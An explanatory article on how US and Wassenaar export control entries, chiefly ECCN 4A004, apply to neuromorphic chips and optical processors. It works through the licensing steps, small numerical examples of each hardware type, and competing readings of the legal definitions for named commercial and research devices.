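# Export control classification of neuromorphic and optical computers

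## How control lists work and what hardware they have to sort

Export controls are laws that require a company or person to get a government license before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Many of them cover "dual-use" items, which are civilian products that also have military uses, such as machine tools, lasers and computers. An export control list catalogues these items. An exporter classifies a product by comparing it with the descriptions on the list to find the entry that fits, if any, and then uses that entry to work out which destinations need a license.

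Control lists classify ordinary computers largely by speed. Neuromorphic chips, which have circuits organized like neurons and synapses, and optical processors, which do part of their computing with light, are harder to classify. The lists name "neural computers" and "optical computers" in an older entry with no minimum performance, while newer entries cover AI accelerators (graphics processing units, or GPUs, and similar chips) based on their measured computing power. A slow laboratory chip can therefore fall under the older entry while a far faster conventional chip does not.

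### Reading an entry

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which contain the US dual-use list. Much of the list's text comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agree on a common list and then write it into their own laws. The Arrangement issues no licenses, so an exporter in Munich answers to European and German authorities and an exporter in California answers to BIS. Governments also add their own entries, such as the US entries for AI accelerators.

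Every entry on the US list has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. BIS's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* explains the code. In 4A004, the 4 is the category, computers, one of ten that run from nuclear materials (0) to aerospace (9). The A is the product group. Every category has the same five groups: equipment, assemblies and components (A), test and production equipment (B), materials (C), software (D) and technology, meaning technical know-how (E). Software for a 4A machine therefore has a 4D number. The range of the last three digits indicates the reason for control (000 to 099 is national security), and the final digit is a serial number.

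The digits are only a rough guide, though, so an exporter has to read the entry itself. Entry 4A090, which covers computers that contain powerful AI accelerators, has a number in the national security range, but its stated reasons for control are regional stability and anti-terrorism.

An entry has a heading, a table of license requirements, a note of license exceptions and a list of items. In eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's continuously updated online copy of the list, the heading of 4A004 covers certain computers and "specially designed" equipment, assemblies and components for them. (The EAR define "specially designed" through a test of whether a part belongs closely enough with a controlled item to share its control.) The phrase "see List of Items Controlled" appears in the heading between the computers and the related equipment. BIS treats the words before that phrase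 as a summary of the list below, and the words after it as a further control. The entry therefore covers the three machines on its list (systolic array computers, neural computers and optical computers) as well as the equipment, assemblies and components specially designed for them.

Neighboring entries use numerical thresholds. 4A003 covers digital computers above 70 weighted teraflops, a measure of arithmetic speed. 4A906 covers quantum computers with 34 or more qubits and sets a maximum error rate for most sizes of machine. 4A004.b and 4A004.c have no numerical threshold and cover any neural or optical computer. Within 4A004, only the .z paragraph uses numbers, to separate out machines that also meet the AI accelerator thresholds.

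### From a number to a license

A reason for control is the policy ground on which BIS restricts an item. Different reasons apply to different countries. National security controls aim to keep goods that would add to military strength away from potential adversaries. Anti-terrorism controls apply to a much shorter list of countries. Regional stability is a less strictly defined foreign policy ground. BIS has used it to control AI accelerators, arguing that large amounts of computing power can support military and intelligence work.

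For most entries, the exporter then checks the Country Chart, a grid with destinations down the side and reasons for control across the top. Two columns apply to all of 4A004, NS Column 2 (national security) and AT Column 1 (anti-terrorism). If there is an X where the destination's row meets either column, the shipment needs a license.

BIS gives an example using an invented entry, 2A000, that has the same two columns. An exporter wants to send a $10,000 item to Chad. The chart has an X for Chad under NS Column 2 and none under AT Column 1. One X is enough to require a license, unless the shipment qualifies for a license exception, which is a standing permission with conditions. Entry 2A000 allows an exception for low-value shipments, but only up to $5,000. It also allows one called GBS, which covers certain destinations and might apply here.

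A $10,000 neural computer in the same crate would be harder to export. Its entry, 4A004, has the same $5,000 ceiling but does not allow GBS. The exporter has to apply for a license, however slow the machine is, unless an exception from outside the entry applies.

The regulation itself lists the destinations where regional stability requirements apply to the fast machines, instead of using the chart, and those destinations changed recently. The August 2026 text of 4A004 applied the requirement worldwide to machines in the upper performance tier. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule in force since 19 November, rescinded that worldwide requirement, which remained from a January 2025 rule that the agency had never enforced. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026),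 licenses are now required for three groups of countries, one of which is the states under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. A machine's ECCN can therefore stay the same while the license requirement for a given destination changes.

### The same sum on four kinds of hardware

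Most of the heavy work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and matrix multiplication is a long series of multiply-accumulates, the operation A × B + C. A very small case is enough to show how the machines differ. Take two inputs, 3 and 2, and two artificial neurons. The first neuron has weights 2 and 1, and the second has weights 1 and 3. The outputs should be:

- first neuron: 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 8
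- second neuron: 1 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 9

A GPU does this with binary numbers. An arithmetic unit computes 2 × 3 + 0 = 6, keeps the 6, then computes 1 × 2 + 6 = 8. Two more multiply-accumulates produce the 9. A real chip has many such units working in step with a clock, and with small whole numbers like these the answer is always exact. Moving the weights from memory to the arithmetic units takes time and energy. The performance thresholds in the newer entries start from a count of these multiply-accumulates per second, so they suit this kind of chip well.

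A neuromorphic chip usually has no such steady rhythm. In *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026) contrast the clocked matrix multiplication of GPUs with hardware that keeps memory beside the computing circuits and acts only when a signal, called a spike, arrives. The number and timing of the spikes carry the information, and an input that sends none causes no work. Suppose the first input sends three spikes and the second sends two. Each spike adds the weight of its connection (the synaptic weight) to a running total in the neuron. When the total reaches a threshold, say 4, the neuron fires a spike and subtracts 4 from the total. The first neuron collects 8 and fires twice, while the second collects 9, fires twice and has 1 left over. Their outputs look identical within this short window, which is one reason a count of multiply-accumulates is an awkward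 measure for such a chip.

Some neuromorphic chips also learn in the hardware. Under a common rule called spike-timing-dependent plasticity, the circuit typically strengthens a connection if a spike arrives through it just before the neuron fires and weakens it if the spike arrives just after. The weight of 2 might become 2.1 without an outside computer calculating the change. The legal definition of a neural computer centers largely on hardware that can alter its own connections based on past data, so an exporter needs to ask the engineers whether a chip can do this.

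The engineering term "neuromorphic" is broad, however. Kashif and colleagues list IBM's NorthPole as neuromorphic hardware, and describe a test in which 16 NorthPole cards ran an ordinary transformer language model with 3 billion parameters and 4-bit weights. That workload is much closer to what GPUs typically run than to a spiking neural network.

An analog in-memory chip does the sum inside the memory array that holds the weights. Each memory cell's conductance, or how easily it lets current through, represents a weight. In this example, the first neuron's weights are cells of 2 and 1 microsiemens, and the inputs are 0.3 volts on the first cell and 0.2 volts on the second. By Ohm's law, the cells pass 0.6 and 0.2 microamperes. These currents add up to 0.8 microamperes on a shared wire, and a converter at the end of the wire turns that into the number 8. The second neuron's wire carries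 0.9 microamperes. The weights never move, which saves energy, but noise and small differences between cells affect the answer. Some designers also call these chips neuromorphic, although nothing in the example sends a spike or learns.

An optical processor multiplies numbers by dimming light. *LightMat-HP* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of parts that the example can follow. Dimming can only multiply brightness by a number between 0 and 1, so the control electronics first divide every number by 4. The inputs become 0.75 and 0.5, and the first neuron's weights become 0.5 and 0.25. Each input gets its own wavelength of light, at 1 milliwatt.

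1. A digital-to-analog converter turns 0.75 into a voltage. The voltage drives a modulator, which splits the light into two arms, shifts one against the other and recombines them. The fraction that emerges is cos²(πV/2V<sub>π</sub>), where V<sub>π</sub> is the voltage at which the output goes dark. One third of V<sub>π</sub> lets 75 percent through.
2. A second modulator in the same path, at half of V<sub>π</sub>, passes 50 percent of what reaches it. Two dimmers in a row multiply: 0.75 × 0.5 leaves 0.375 milliwatts.
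3. The other wavelength goes through its own pair of modulators. There 0.5 × 0.25 leaves 0.125 milliwatts.
4. A combiner merges the two beams. Because the wavelengths differ, they do not interfere, and their powers add up to 0.5 milliwatts.
5. A photodetector turns the light into a current and an analog-to-digital converter turns the current into a number. The electronics multiply by 16 to undo the scaling, and the result is 8.

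The second neuron's light comes to 0.1875 + 0.375 = 0.5625 milliwatts, which represents 9. The two answers differ by a sixteenth of a milliwatt, so a disturbance of half that is enough to produce the wrong whole number. Gong and colleagues ran 200 random multiplications at each of several precisions on their prototype. The average error was 0.61, or 7.79 percent, with 3-bit numbers and 171.98, or 16.26 percent, with 7-bit numbers. To reduce the error, they cut long numbers into short slices, multiply the slices with light and add the results digitally, which can bring the error of a sum of products below 1 percent. Better converters also help, but finer resolution uses more power, as Brunner, Shastri and colleagues point out in *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics*.

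Brightness cannot be negative, so the device in *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* (2026) represents negative numbers using two detection ports, whose signals the electronics subtract. Its core handles 16 × 16 blocks, and a controller splits larger matrices into blocks of that size. Electronics perform all the neural network's operations other than matrix multiplication, such as normalization and activation functions, between optical steps.

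Larger machines divide the work between optics and electronics in the same way. Physics World describes Lightelligence's PACE processor as a hybrid system with more than 16,000 photonic components and a 64 × 64 array of optical weight modulators. According to Lightelligence's *Photonic Arithmetic Computing Engine*, the input passes from ordinary on-chip electronic memory through a digital-to-analog converter to the modulators. *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (Hua, Divita and Yu, 2025) reports that a separate electronic chip in the same package handles logic, memory and control.

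Optical computers keep so much electronics for physical reasons. Ferreira de Lima and Prucnal give two in *Primer on silicon neuromorphic photonic processors*. An electronic logic gate takes in a voltage and puts out a voltage, so one gate can drive the next. Most nonlinear optical devices must put out light at a different wavelength from the light that drives them, so a gate cannot drive another gate like itself. Splitting a beam to feed several gates also dims it, so the level that represented a "1" no longer does. Gong and colleagues add that mature optical memory does not exist. These limits bear directly on the legal term "optical computer", which requires logic elements based on directly coupled optical devices.

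The engineering families also overlap. Ferreira de Lima and Prucnal describe a photonic neural network in which each neuron sends its output on its own wavelength, tunable rings weight the light, and a detector's current then modulates the wavelength of the receiving neuron. This design is both neuromorphic and optical, so its exporter would have to check it against both terms.

### The order of decisions

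An exporter or official with one of these devices on the desk has five decisions to make, and the order saves work.

1. Describe the device. The useful facts are what carries the data (charge, spikes or light), where the weights sit, whether the hardware can change them, and what lies between the converters. It also matters whether the product is a bare chip, a board or a complete computer, since a bare chip may belong in Category 3, electronics.
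2. Test it against the named architectures in 4A004. Speed is irrelevant at this point.
3. Test it against the AI accelerator thresholds. This applies whatever the answer to step 2 was: a fast neural computer goes into the .z paragraph of 4A004, and a fast device that is neither a neural nor an optical computer may still fall under an accelerator entry.
4. Classify the software and know-how that go with it, which have entries of their own in groups D and E.
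5. Find the license rule for that ECCN and that destination.

BIS's official order of review places a few checks ahead of these. If the State Department's munitions list describes the item, the EAR do not apply to it. Otherwise, the exporter checks the Commerce list's entries for military and spacecraft items, which override the rest, and then goes through the remaining entries of the product group from the beginning. An item that matches no entry in any category gets the designation EAR99, but it may still need a license if the EAR restrict its destination, buyer or intended use.

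## Deciding whether a chip is a "neural computer"

4A004 has no performance threshold, so it covers any neural computer, including a digital one, however slow it is. A neural computer with only a few hundred neurons needs a license, or an exception, for every destination marked under NS Column 2. An ordinary digital computer rated at 60 weighted teraflops, by contrast, falls below the threshold in 4A003 and can go to all but a handful of embargoed countries without a license.

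### An entry that has hardly moved

The Wassenaar lists date from 1996. The Arrangement succeeded COCOM, the committee the United States and its allies used to restrict exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War, and took over much of its list. Neural and optical computing were popular research areas in COCOM's last years, so 4A004 probably began on COCOM's list. The 2001 edition of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Category 4* already has the same three machines in the same order, with the same $5,000 ceiling for low-value shipments, and the 2008 edition repeats them unchanged.

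Governments rewrote the digital computer control repeatedly over the same period. In 2001 the threshold was 6,500 million theoretical operations per second. By 2008 the US list used weighted teraflops, with a threshold of 0.75. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017) records a rise from 16 to 29, and its *Summary of Changes* (2021) records a rise from 29 to 70, about 93 times the 2008 figure.

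The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions and Request for Comments* (2023) explains the reasoning behind such increases. It raised a related threshold, for software and know-how, from 15 to 24 weighted teraflops. BIS expected single processors to reach 2.5 weighted teraflops by 2025, and manufacturers could already link eight of them without special expertise. Systems built from ordinary parts would therefore soon have reached 20 weighted teraflops, above the old limit. The rule also added the words "For the purposes of" to the technical notes of 4A004 and left the rest of the entry unchanged.

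Paragraphs a to c contain no numerical threshold that governments could raise, so to relax the entry they would have to rewrite its definitions. The 2017 Wassenaar revision moved those definitions from the general glossary at the back of the list to technical notes under the entry, but the table presents this as a change of format. Whether a chip is a neural computer therefore depends almost entirely on how one reads a one-sentence definition.

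### Taking the definition apart

In the eCFR text, a neural computer is a computational device that its makers designed or modified "to mimic the behavior of a neuron" or of a group of neurons. After that comes "i.e." and a longer description, which an exporter can combine with the opening words into three tests:

1. Purpose: the designers set out to imitate neurons.
2. Hardware: the device stands out for hardware that can modulate "the weights and numbers of the interconnections" among many computing elements.
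3. Cause: those changes are based on previous data.

In the definition, "i.e." means "that is", so the description after it defines what legally counts as imitating a neuron. IBM's TrueNorth, a 2014 chip with a million spiking neurons, plainly imitates neurons in the ordinary sense, but the chip could not learn, and engineers trained its networks on other computers. On the natural reading, it is therefore not a neural computer. If the definition said "e.g." instead, TrueNorth would qualify, because learning would be only one example of imitation.

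The phrase "weights and numbers" is more awkward. The neuron in the earlier example has two connections, with weights 2 and 1. A learning rule that moves the 2 to 2.1 changes a weight but not the number of connections. To change the number, the hardware would have to add or remove a connection, which neuroscientists call structural plasticity.

If learning pushes the weight of 1 down to 0, the neuron behaves as though it had a single connection, although the memory slot for the other remains. If a zero weight counts as a missing connection, nearly every chip that learns also changes the number of its connections, and the word "numbers" adds very little to the definition. If only creating or deleting a connection counts, some learning chips fall outside the definition. The first, looser reading seems better, since the definition is about behavior and a connection of weight zero has no effect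 on behavior. It is still only a reading, but an exporter who relied on the stricter one to avoid a license would be depending heavily on the word "and" in the definition.

The word "capability" is easier to interpret. It refers to what the hardware can do, regardless of how the buyer plans to use it. A chip with learning circuits is capable of learning even if the customer never switches them on. A version made without those circuits would be a different product and would be classified differently.

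### Loading weights or learning them

The hardest question is what "based on previous data" means. Suppose an engineer trains a network on photographs using a cluster of GPUs, then copies the weights into a chip. The chip's connections now reflect past data, but has its hardware modulated them?

On a broad reading, the chip meets this part of the definition because its weight memory can change and data determined what went into it. But that reading also covers the neural network circuits in a phone and any GPU running a language model, since both hold trained weights in writable memory. Only the purpose test would exclude them, and manufacturers make that argument harder when they sell a product as a "neural processing unit".

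On a narrow reading, the hardware itself must make the change in response to data it has processed. Only chips that learn would count.

The wording favors the narrow reading. The definition covers devices "distinguished by" their hardware capability, so the capability has to set neural computers apart from other computers, which writable memory does not do. "Modulate" is also an odd verb for copying a file. The rest of the list also supports the narrow reading. If running a trained network were enough to make a machine a neural computer, many of the AI accelerator machines in 4A090 would belong in 4A004.z instead, and accelerators that fall below the newer thresholds would still need licenses under an entry with no threshold.

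The broad reading would control every phone that can label a photograph. It is hard to believe that governments meant this while raising the digital threshold step by step to 70 teraflops. Still, the sentence doesn't specify where or when the learning has to happen, or that the "previous data" must have passed through the device. An official worried about drones that recognize targets might also reasonably care more about running a network than about training it in the field.

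In some systems, a host processor calculates new weights between runs and writes them into the neuromorphic chip. A box that contains both the chip and the host can therefore learn, although the chip alone can't. On the narrow reading, the box is more likely to count as a neural computer than the chip sold by itself.

### The empty paragraph in Category 3

The old US list also controlled "neural network integrated circuits", in paragraph 3A001.a.9 of the electronics category. In the 2001 edition of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Category 3*, those four words are the whole paragraph, with no threshold or definition. The list puts double quotation marks around terms it defines, and in 2001 it put them around "neural computers" but not around "neural network integrated circuits".

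The drafters thus had two terms, a loose one for chips that run neural networks and a defined one for machines that can alter their connections. This is some evidence that the defined term was narrower, but the wording may differ only because a.9 covered chips and 4A004 covers computers.

In 2001, paragraph a.2, which covers chips rated for extreme temperatures, named neural network chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Category 3* (2012) no longer lists them in a.2, but this probably made little difference because it keeps a.9, which covered such chips at any temperature. By August 2026, a.9 was empty and marked "Reserved".

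The exact date when a.9 was removed is unclear, but the published changes narrow it down. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2015) doesn't list its deletion, and neither do the summaries for 2016, 2017, 2018 and 2021. BIS's October 2023 rule, which implemented the 2022 decisions, made only editorial changes to 3A001. If the United States followed Wassenaar here, as it usually does, the deletion came in a revision before 2015, in the 2019 revision or in one after 2022.

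None of these documents gives a reason. A likely one is that neural network circuits had become common. By the late 2010s manufacturers were building them into new phones, so an entry without a threshold would have covered many consumer chips.

The deletion also weakens the case for reading 4A004.b broadly, because a broad reading would restore controls on much of what governments had removed from the list. A defender of the broad reading could reply that governments kept 4A004, perhaps so that it would still control some of those items. The simpler explanation is that few people were exporting neural computers and nobody saw a need to change the entry.

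### Five kinds of chip

The answers below are interpretations of the legal text, based on its wording and on how each chip works. None comes from a BIS ruling or a manufacturer's published ECCN.

| Device | Designed to imitate neurons? | What changes the connections | If the hardware must learn | If loading trained weights is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Loihi 2 | Yes | Learning circuits in the cores | Very likely a neural computer | Neural computer |
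| BrainChip Akida | Yes | On-chip learning in the last layer | Probably a neural computer | Neural computer |
| SpiNNaker2 | Yes | Software on the chip's own processors | Uncertain | Neural computer |
| IBM NorthPole | Loosely | An outside computer, before the run | Not a neural computer | Probably a neural computer |
| Ordinary GPU | No | General-purpose software | Not a neural computer | Only if the purpose test is ignored |

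Loihi 2, a research chip that Intel introduced in 2021, is the clearest case of a "neural computer". It has 128 neuromorphic cores and supports up to a million neurons, which exchange spikes. The circuits that update connections are in the cores, close to the memory that holds the weights. A typical learning rule keeps a "trace" for each input, a number that jumps when a spike arrives and then gradually decreases.

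Say the trace jumps to 1 and halves at every time step. If the neuron fires two steps later, the trace has fallen to 0.25. With a learning rate of 0.4, the weight grows by 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, from 2 to 2.1. Loihi 2 also supports "three-factor" rules, which multiply the change by another signal, such as a reward. With a reward of 0 the weight stays at 2, and with a reward of −1 it drops to 1.9.

This closely matches the cause test, because the hardware keeps a record of earlier data and uses it to alter the connection. The best counterargument is that the learning circuits don't change the number of connections. They only adjust existing ones, and making a new one means rewriting the chip's connection tables. That argument is weak if a weight of zero counts as removing a connection. For a successor to Loihi 2, the exporter would need to find out whether Intel had kept the learning circuits.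 Making the chip larger or faster would not change the answer under paragraph b.

Akida is a commercial product for cameras, microphones and other sensors. Developers train most of the network on an ordinary computer and convert it for the chip, which can then learn new categories in its last layer. For instance, it can use a few pictures of a new face to assign neurons to that face, without the original training data.

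The weights in this last layer are single bits, so changing a weight from 0 to 1 in effect adds a connection and changing it back removes one. Changing the weights therefore arguably changes the number of connections too, although a strict reader could object if the learning rule keeps the total constant by removing one connection for every one it adds. Akida's exporter might also argue that a single learning layer is too small a part of the chip to count. However, the definition sets no minimum share, and BrainChip advertises on-chip learning, so it is difficult to claim that the feature doesn't distinguish the product.

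The Technical University of Dresden and the University of Manchester developed SpiNNaker2. It has about 150 small Arm processor cores, related to those in household electronics, a network for passing spikes between them, and circuits that speed up common calculations. Each core simulates many neurons in software. The designers clearly meant to imitate neurons, and the chip's software can create and delete connections by editing a table, so the chip can satisfy the word "numbers" more easily than one with fixed learning circuits.

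The word "hardware" makes SpiNNaker2 hard to classify. If learning software on programmable cores counts as a hardware capability, an office computer running the same simulation has that capability too. The exporter could argue that the chip is a digital multiprocessor and that all the learning is in the code. An official could reply that the spike network and memory layout exist only for this kind of simulation, and that nobody would build an office computer that way. Both positions are reasonable, so an official classification would be more useful for SpiNNaker2 than for any of the other four devices.

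NorthPole is easier to classify. IBM took the idea of putting memory beside computation from the brain, and each of the chip's 256 cores has its own memory. But the chip doesn't use spikes and only runs networks that are already trained, so it is not a neural computer on the narrow reading, even though engineers often call it neuromorphic. It probably is one on the broad reading. The only serious objection would be that a design "inspired by the brain" is very different from one that mimics a neuron.

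A GPU does not meet the definition of a "neural computer", because its hardware is not distinguished by an ability to modulate connections. Training a network on a GPU changes billions of weights on the basis of data, but those weights are numbers in general-purpose memory, and the connections exist only in the program. The same circuits can render a video game or simulate the weather. Powerful GPUs have their own control entries.

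### Why a TPU is not a "systolic array computer"

Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) can mislead an exporter in the opposite direction, because engineers and the export rules use the same term, "systolic array". A systolic array is a grid of simple arithmetic cells through which data moves in step with a clock. The grid in Google's first TPU had 256 by 256 cells.

A two-by-two grid is enough for the sum in the earlier example, which has inputs 3 and 2. The left column holds the first neuron's weights, 2 above 1. The right column holds the second neuron's weights, 1 above 3.

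1. On the first tick, the input 3 enters the top left cell. The cell computes 2 × 3 = 6 and passes the 6 down.
2. On the second tick, the input 2 enters the bottom left cell, which computes 1 × 2 + 6 = 8. That is the first answer. Meanwhile the 3 has moved to the top right cell, which computes 1 × 3 = 3 and passes it down.
3. On the third tick, the 2 reaches the bottom right cell, which computes 3 × 2 + 3 = 9.

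The user chose only the weights and the inputs. Inputs move right, sums move down, and each cell multiplies and adds because Google's engineers laid out the chip that way.

4A004.a defines a systolic array computer as one in which the user can dynamically control the flow and modification of data "at the logic gate level". A logic gate is the smallest unit of a digital circuit, and a single multiplier contains hundreds or thousands of them. A TPU programmer works with whole matrices and cannot reroute signals between gates. The TPU therefore falls outside 4A004.a, even though it is the best-known systolic array.

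A machine built from field programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) comes closer. An FPGA is a chip whose user can set the logic functions and the wiring between them after manufacture. If such a machine rewires itself while it runs, it arguably meets the definition. One that keeps the configuration it loads at startup is more doubtful, because the definition includes the word "dynamically". The FPGAs themselves have a separate entry, 3A001.a.7, which does have thresholds: more than 700 digital inputs and outputs, or 500 gigabits per second of combined one-way peak transceiver speed.

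### When the product is a bare chip

Intel's Hala Point system, which puts 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in one chassis, is clearly a computer. A single unmounted Akida chip is harder to classify because it could be a neural computer, a component of one, or simply an integrated circuit.

The text gives some support to treating the chip as a neural computer. The technical notes define systolic array computers and optical computers as "computers", but neural computers as "computational devices", and a chip that learns is a computational device. But the note only explains a term that appears under the heading "Computers", and most people would not call a chip a computer if it still needs a board, a power supply and a host processor. The case for treating a chip as a neural computer is stronger for Loihi 2, which contains small general-purpose processors, than for a chip that can only assist a host.

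Even if the chip is not a computer, 4A004 also covers components specially designed for the machines it lists, so a chip made only for Hala Point would fall under the same entry. The distinction still matters because the EAR's "specially designed" test releases certain parts, including some that are equivalent to parts already used in uncontrolled products in production. A learning chip that its manufacturer also puts into doorbell cameras might qualify for release as a component, but not if it is itself a neural computer, because the entry then lists it directly.

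In Category 3, a.9 is now empty, so a neuromorphic chip falls under 3A001 only if it has some other listed feature, such as radiation hardening, a rating for use above 125°C or below −55°C, or a fast analog-to-digital converter. Notes at the start of the category give some chips the status of the equipment they serve. One note applies to integrated circuits that are described in a.3 to a.9 or a few other paragraphs and have a fixed function in other equipment. When a.9 listed neural network chips, a chip designed for a specific function in a neural computer took the computer's status. Now the note doesn't cover a neuromorphic chip that matches none of the remaining paragraphs, and the exporter has to go back to the component wording in 4A004.

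The classification matters more now than it did in 2001 and 2012. In those years, a chip in a.9 needed a license for the same countries as a neural computer, but it could use license exception GBS, which neural computers could not. Today, a chip that is outside both 4A004 and 3A001 and below the AI accelerator thresholds falls under a lightly controlled entry such as 3A991, or under EAR99. If the chip is classified under 4A004 instead, it needs a license or an exception for every NS Column 2 destination.

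Under a note to entry 4A003, a digital computer built into other equipment takes that equipment's control status if it is essential to the equipment but not its principal element. Entry 4A004 has no such note, but a general interpretation in the EAR mostly makes up for this, because the license status of a complete machine normally extends to the usual parts built into it. The doorbell camera can therefore be exported as a camera, but a tray of the same learning chips sent to the factory that assembles it may need a license. BIS classifies products on request, and until it answers, the cautious course is to treat a bare chip that learns as 4A004.

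## Deciding whether a machine is an "optical computer"

Paragraph c of 4A004 covers optical computers and, like the paragraph on neural computers, has no performance threshold. A computer meets the definition in the eCFR text if it was designed or modified to "use light to represent data" and its "computational logic elements" are "based on directly coupled optical devices".

Optical processors easily pass the first test, which is whether a machine represents data with light. The wording doesn't specify how light must do this, so a beam qualifies whether it switches on and off or varies continuously in brightness. A fiber-optic cable also represents data with light, so the second test has to separate optical computers from other equipment that does this. Its wording is hard to apply to the machines that companies now build.

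### What "directly coupled" means

The term "directly coupled" comes from electronics, where it describes a circuit in which the output of one stage drives the next with no capacitor or transformer in between. The optical equivalent is a pair of devices in which the light leaving one enters the other. If a detector turns the light into a current that drives a new modulator, electronics couple the two optical devices.

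The term "computational logic elements" is vaguer. A logic element could be a gate, which takes in bits and outputs a bit, or any part that carries out a step of the calculation. In the earlier example, two modulators in a row multiplied an input by a weight, with light passing directly from one to the other, and the optical path ended at a detector. Electronics stored the answer and would also have applied the activation function (the nonlinear step that follows each layer's multiplication) and prepared the next layer's input.

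On a broad reading, the modulators are the logic elements. They are optical and directly coupled, so the machine is an optical computer. On a narrow reading, the logic elements include the parts that act on the result, and light has to link one element to the next throughout the calculation. The machine is then not an optical computer, because the first detector turns the light into electricity. A network with ten layers would typically make this conversion at least ten times.

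### Lightmatter's tensor cores

Lightmatter, a Californian company, published a photonic processor in *Nature* in April 2025. Its main parts are photonic tensor cores, blocks of optical components that multiply matrices. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* explains how the machine handles numbers, and the first neuron from the earlier example, with weights 2 and 1 and inputs 3 and 2, can follow the same path:

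1. Digital circuits divide each block of numbers by its largest value. The weights become 1 and 0.5, and the inputs become 1 and 0.667.
2. Converters turn the numbers into analog signals, and a tensor core multiplies and adds with light: 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.667 = 1.333.
3. Detectors turn the result into an electrical signal. An amplifier strengthens it, say by a factor of 2, so that small differences survive the next conversion. An analog-to-digital converter reads 2.667.
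4. Digital circuits divide by 2 and restore the two scale factors: 1.333 × 2 × 3 = 8.
5. Electronics store the 8 and prepare the next layer's input.

Light carries the data only in step 2, but most of the arithmetic happens there. Dumé (2025) reports in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers* that the package has four 128 × 128 cores. One pass through a core therefore performs 16,384 multiply-accumulates and leaves the electronics with 128 results. The machine's parts, however, are mostly electronic. Lightmatter counts 50 billion transistors and 1 million photonic components, a ratio of 50,000 to 1. The processor uses 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power. The phrase "based on" doesn't indicate which of these measures matters.

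On the broad reading, Lightmatter's processor is probably an optical computer, because optical components linked by waveguides do nearly all the multiplying. On the narrow reading it isn't one, because each layer's result passes through electronics before light carries it again.

A mesh of interferometers fits the broad reading even better. Each interferometer works like a modulator in the earlier example but has two outputs, and a phase shifter sets how much light leaves through each. The review *Silicon Photonic Phase Shifters and Their Applications* describes a network that used 56 interferometers to multiply matrices. In such a mesh, the outputs of one interferometer feed the next, so light can cross a long chain of directly coupled devices before it reaches a detector. The network's design also assigns the activation function to a separate optical unit. A machine with a working unit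 of that kind would probably fit the narrow reading too.

### Q.ANT and Lightelligence

Q.ANT, a company in Stuttgart, sells a photonic processor as a plug-in card for a server with an ordinary x86 processor. Q.ANT's *The Photonic AI Accelerator* (2026) diagrams a multiplication as four parts in a row, apparently a laser, two interferometers and a detector. This arrangement closely resembles the pair of modulators in the example, and its chain of directly coupled optical devices is only two long.

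The card's software library separates "native" operations, such as matrix multiplication, from operations it builds from them, such as the activation functions ReLU and softmax. One native operation is a cosine, which is nonlinear, so Q.ANT's exporter can't argue that light does only linear arithmetic. The exporter could better argue that a detector ends the optical path after each operation, linear or not, before the next begins.

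On the broad reading, the card is an optical computer because two coupled interferometers do the multiplication. Q.ANT rates it at 8 billion operations per second, about one eight-thousandth of the figure for Lightmatter's processor, but its low speed doesn't exempt it because paragraph c sets no minimum. On the narrow reading, the card is not an optical computer.

It also matters whether the exporter classifies the card or the whole server. A host processor can help make a neuromorphic system a neural computer, but it adds electronic logic elements to optical hardware, so Q.ANT's server is less likely to be an optical computer than the card alone. An official could still argue that the card is itself a computer, but that argument is awkward because the card needs a host to run programs.

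Lightelligence's PACE gives the exporter a stronger argument. It represents each input as light or darkness, and its 64 × 64 optical array multiplies and adds. Electronics then compare each total with a programmable threshold, and the results go back through the optics until they stop changing.

With the same weights as before, both inputs on, and thresholds of 4 and 3, the first total is 2 + 1 = 3, which is below 4, so the first output is dark. The second total is 1 + 3 = 4, which is at least 3, so the second output is lit. On the next pass, only the second input is on, so the totals are 1 and 3. The outputs stay the same, so they are the final result.

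Electronics perform PACE's threshold comparison, which is its closest equivalent to a logic gate because it turns a range of totals into a 0 or a 1. If "logic element" means a part that performs such comparisons, PACE's logic elements are electronic and the machine is not an optical computer. If it means a part that does arithmetic, the 4,096 optical weights are enough to bring PACE under paragraph c.

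The same dispute will probably arise over most commercial machines. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing*, by Liu, Hua and colleagues at Lightelligence (2026), describes an industry that has largely settled on hybrids of this type.

### Machines that send light through open space

Some machines use lenses, mirrors and displays instead of waveguides on a chip. LightOn, a French company, sold one as a co-processor for ordinary computers. *LightOn Optical Processing Unit* (Brossollet, Cappelli and colleagues, 2021) rates it at 1,500 trillion operations per second. A display imprints the data on a laser beam, a scattering material mixes the light in a fixed random pattern, and a camera records the result. The camera returns the data to electronics, so the narrow reading excludes this machine too. The broad reading includes it only if scattering material can be a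 logic element.

Microsoft's analog optical computer is a useful test case for the word "directly". *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization*, by Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, describes a machine that repeatedly passes a signal through a loop of three-dimensional optics and analog electronics. Tiny lamps represent the data, a display dims their light according to the weights, and detectors add it up. Analog circuits then apply the nonlinear function and drive the lamps again. The loop needs no digital converter, but the machine still fails the narrow test because an electric current separates one pass of light from the next, though it arguably passes the broad test.

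A passive diffractive network is a stack of patterned plates, each of which bends light onto the next, with no electronics until a camera at the end. *Photons power AI chip, calculations at speed of light* (Laser Focus World, 2026) describes a University of Sydney prototype that does something similar on a chip, computing as light travels through nanostructures tens of micrometers across.

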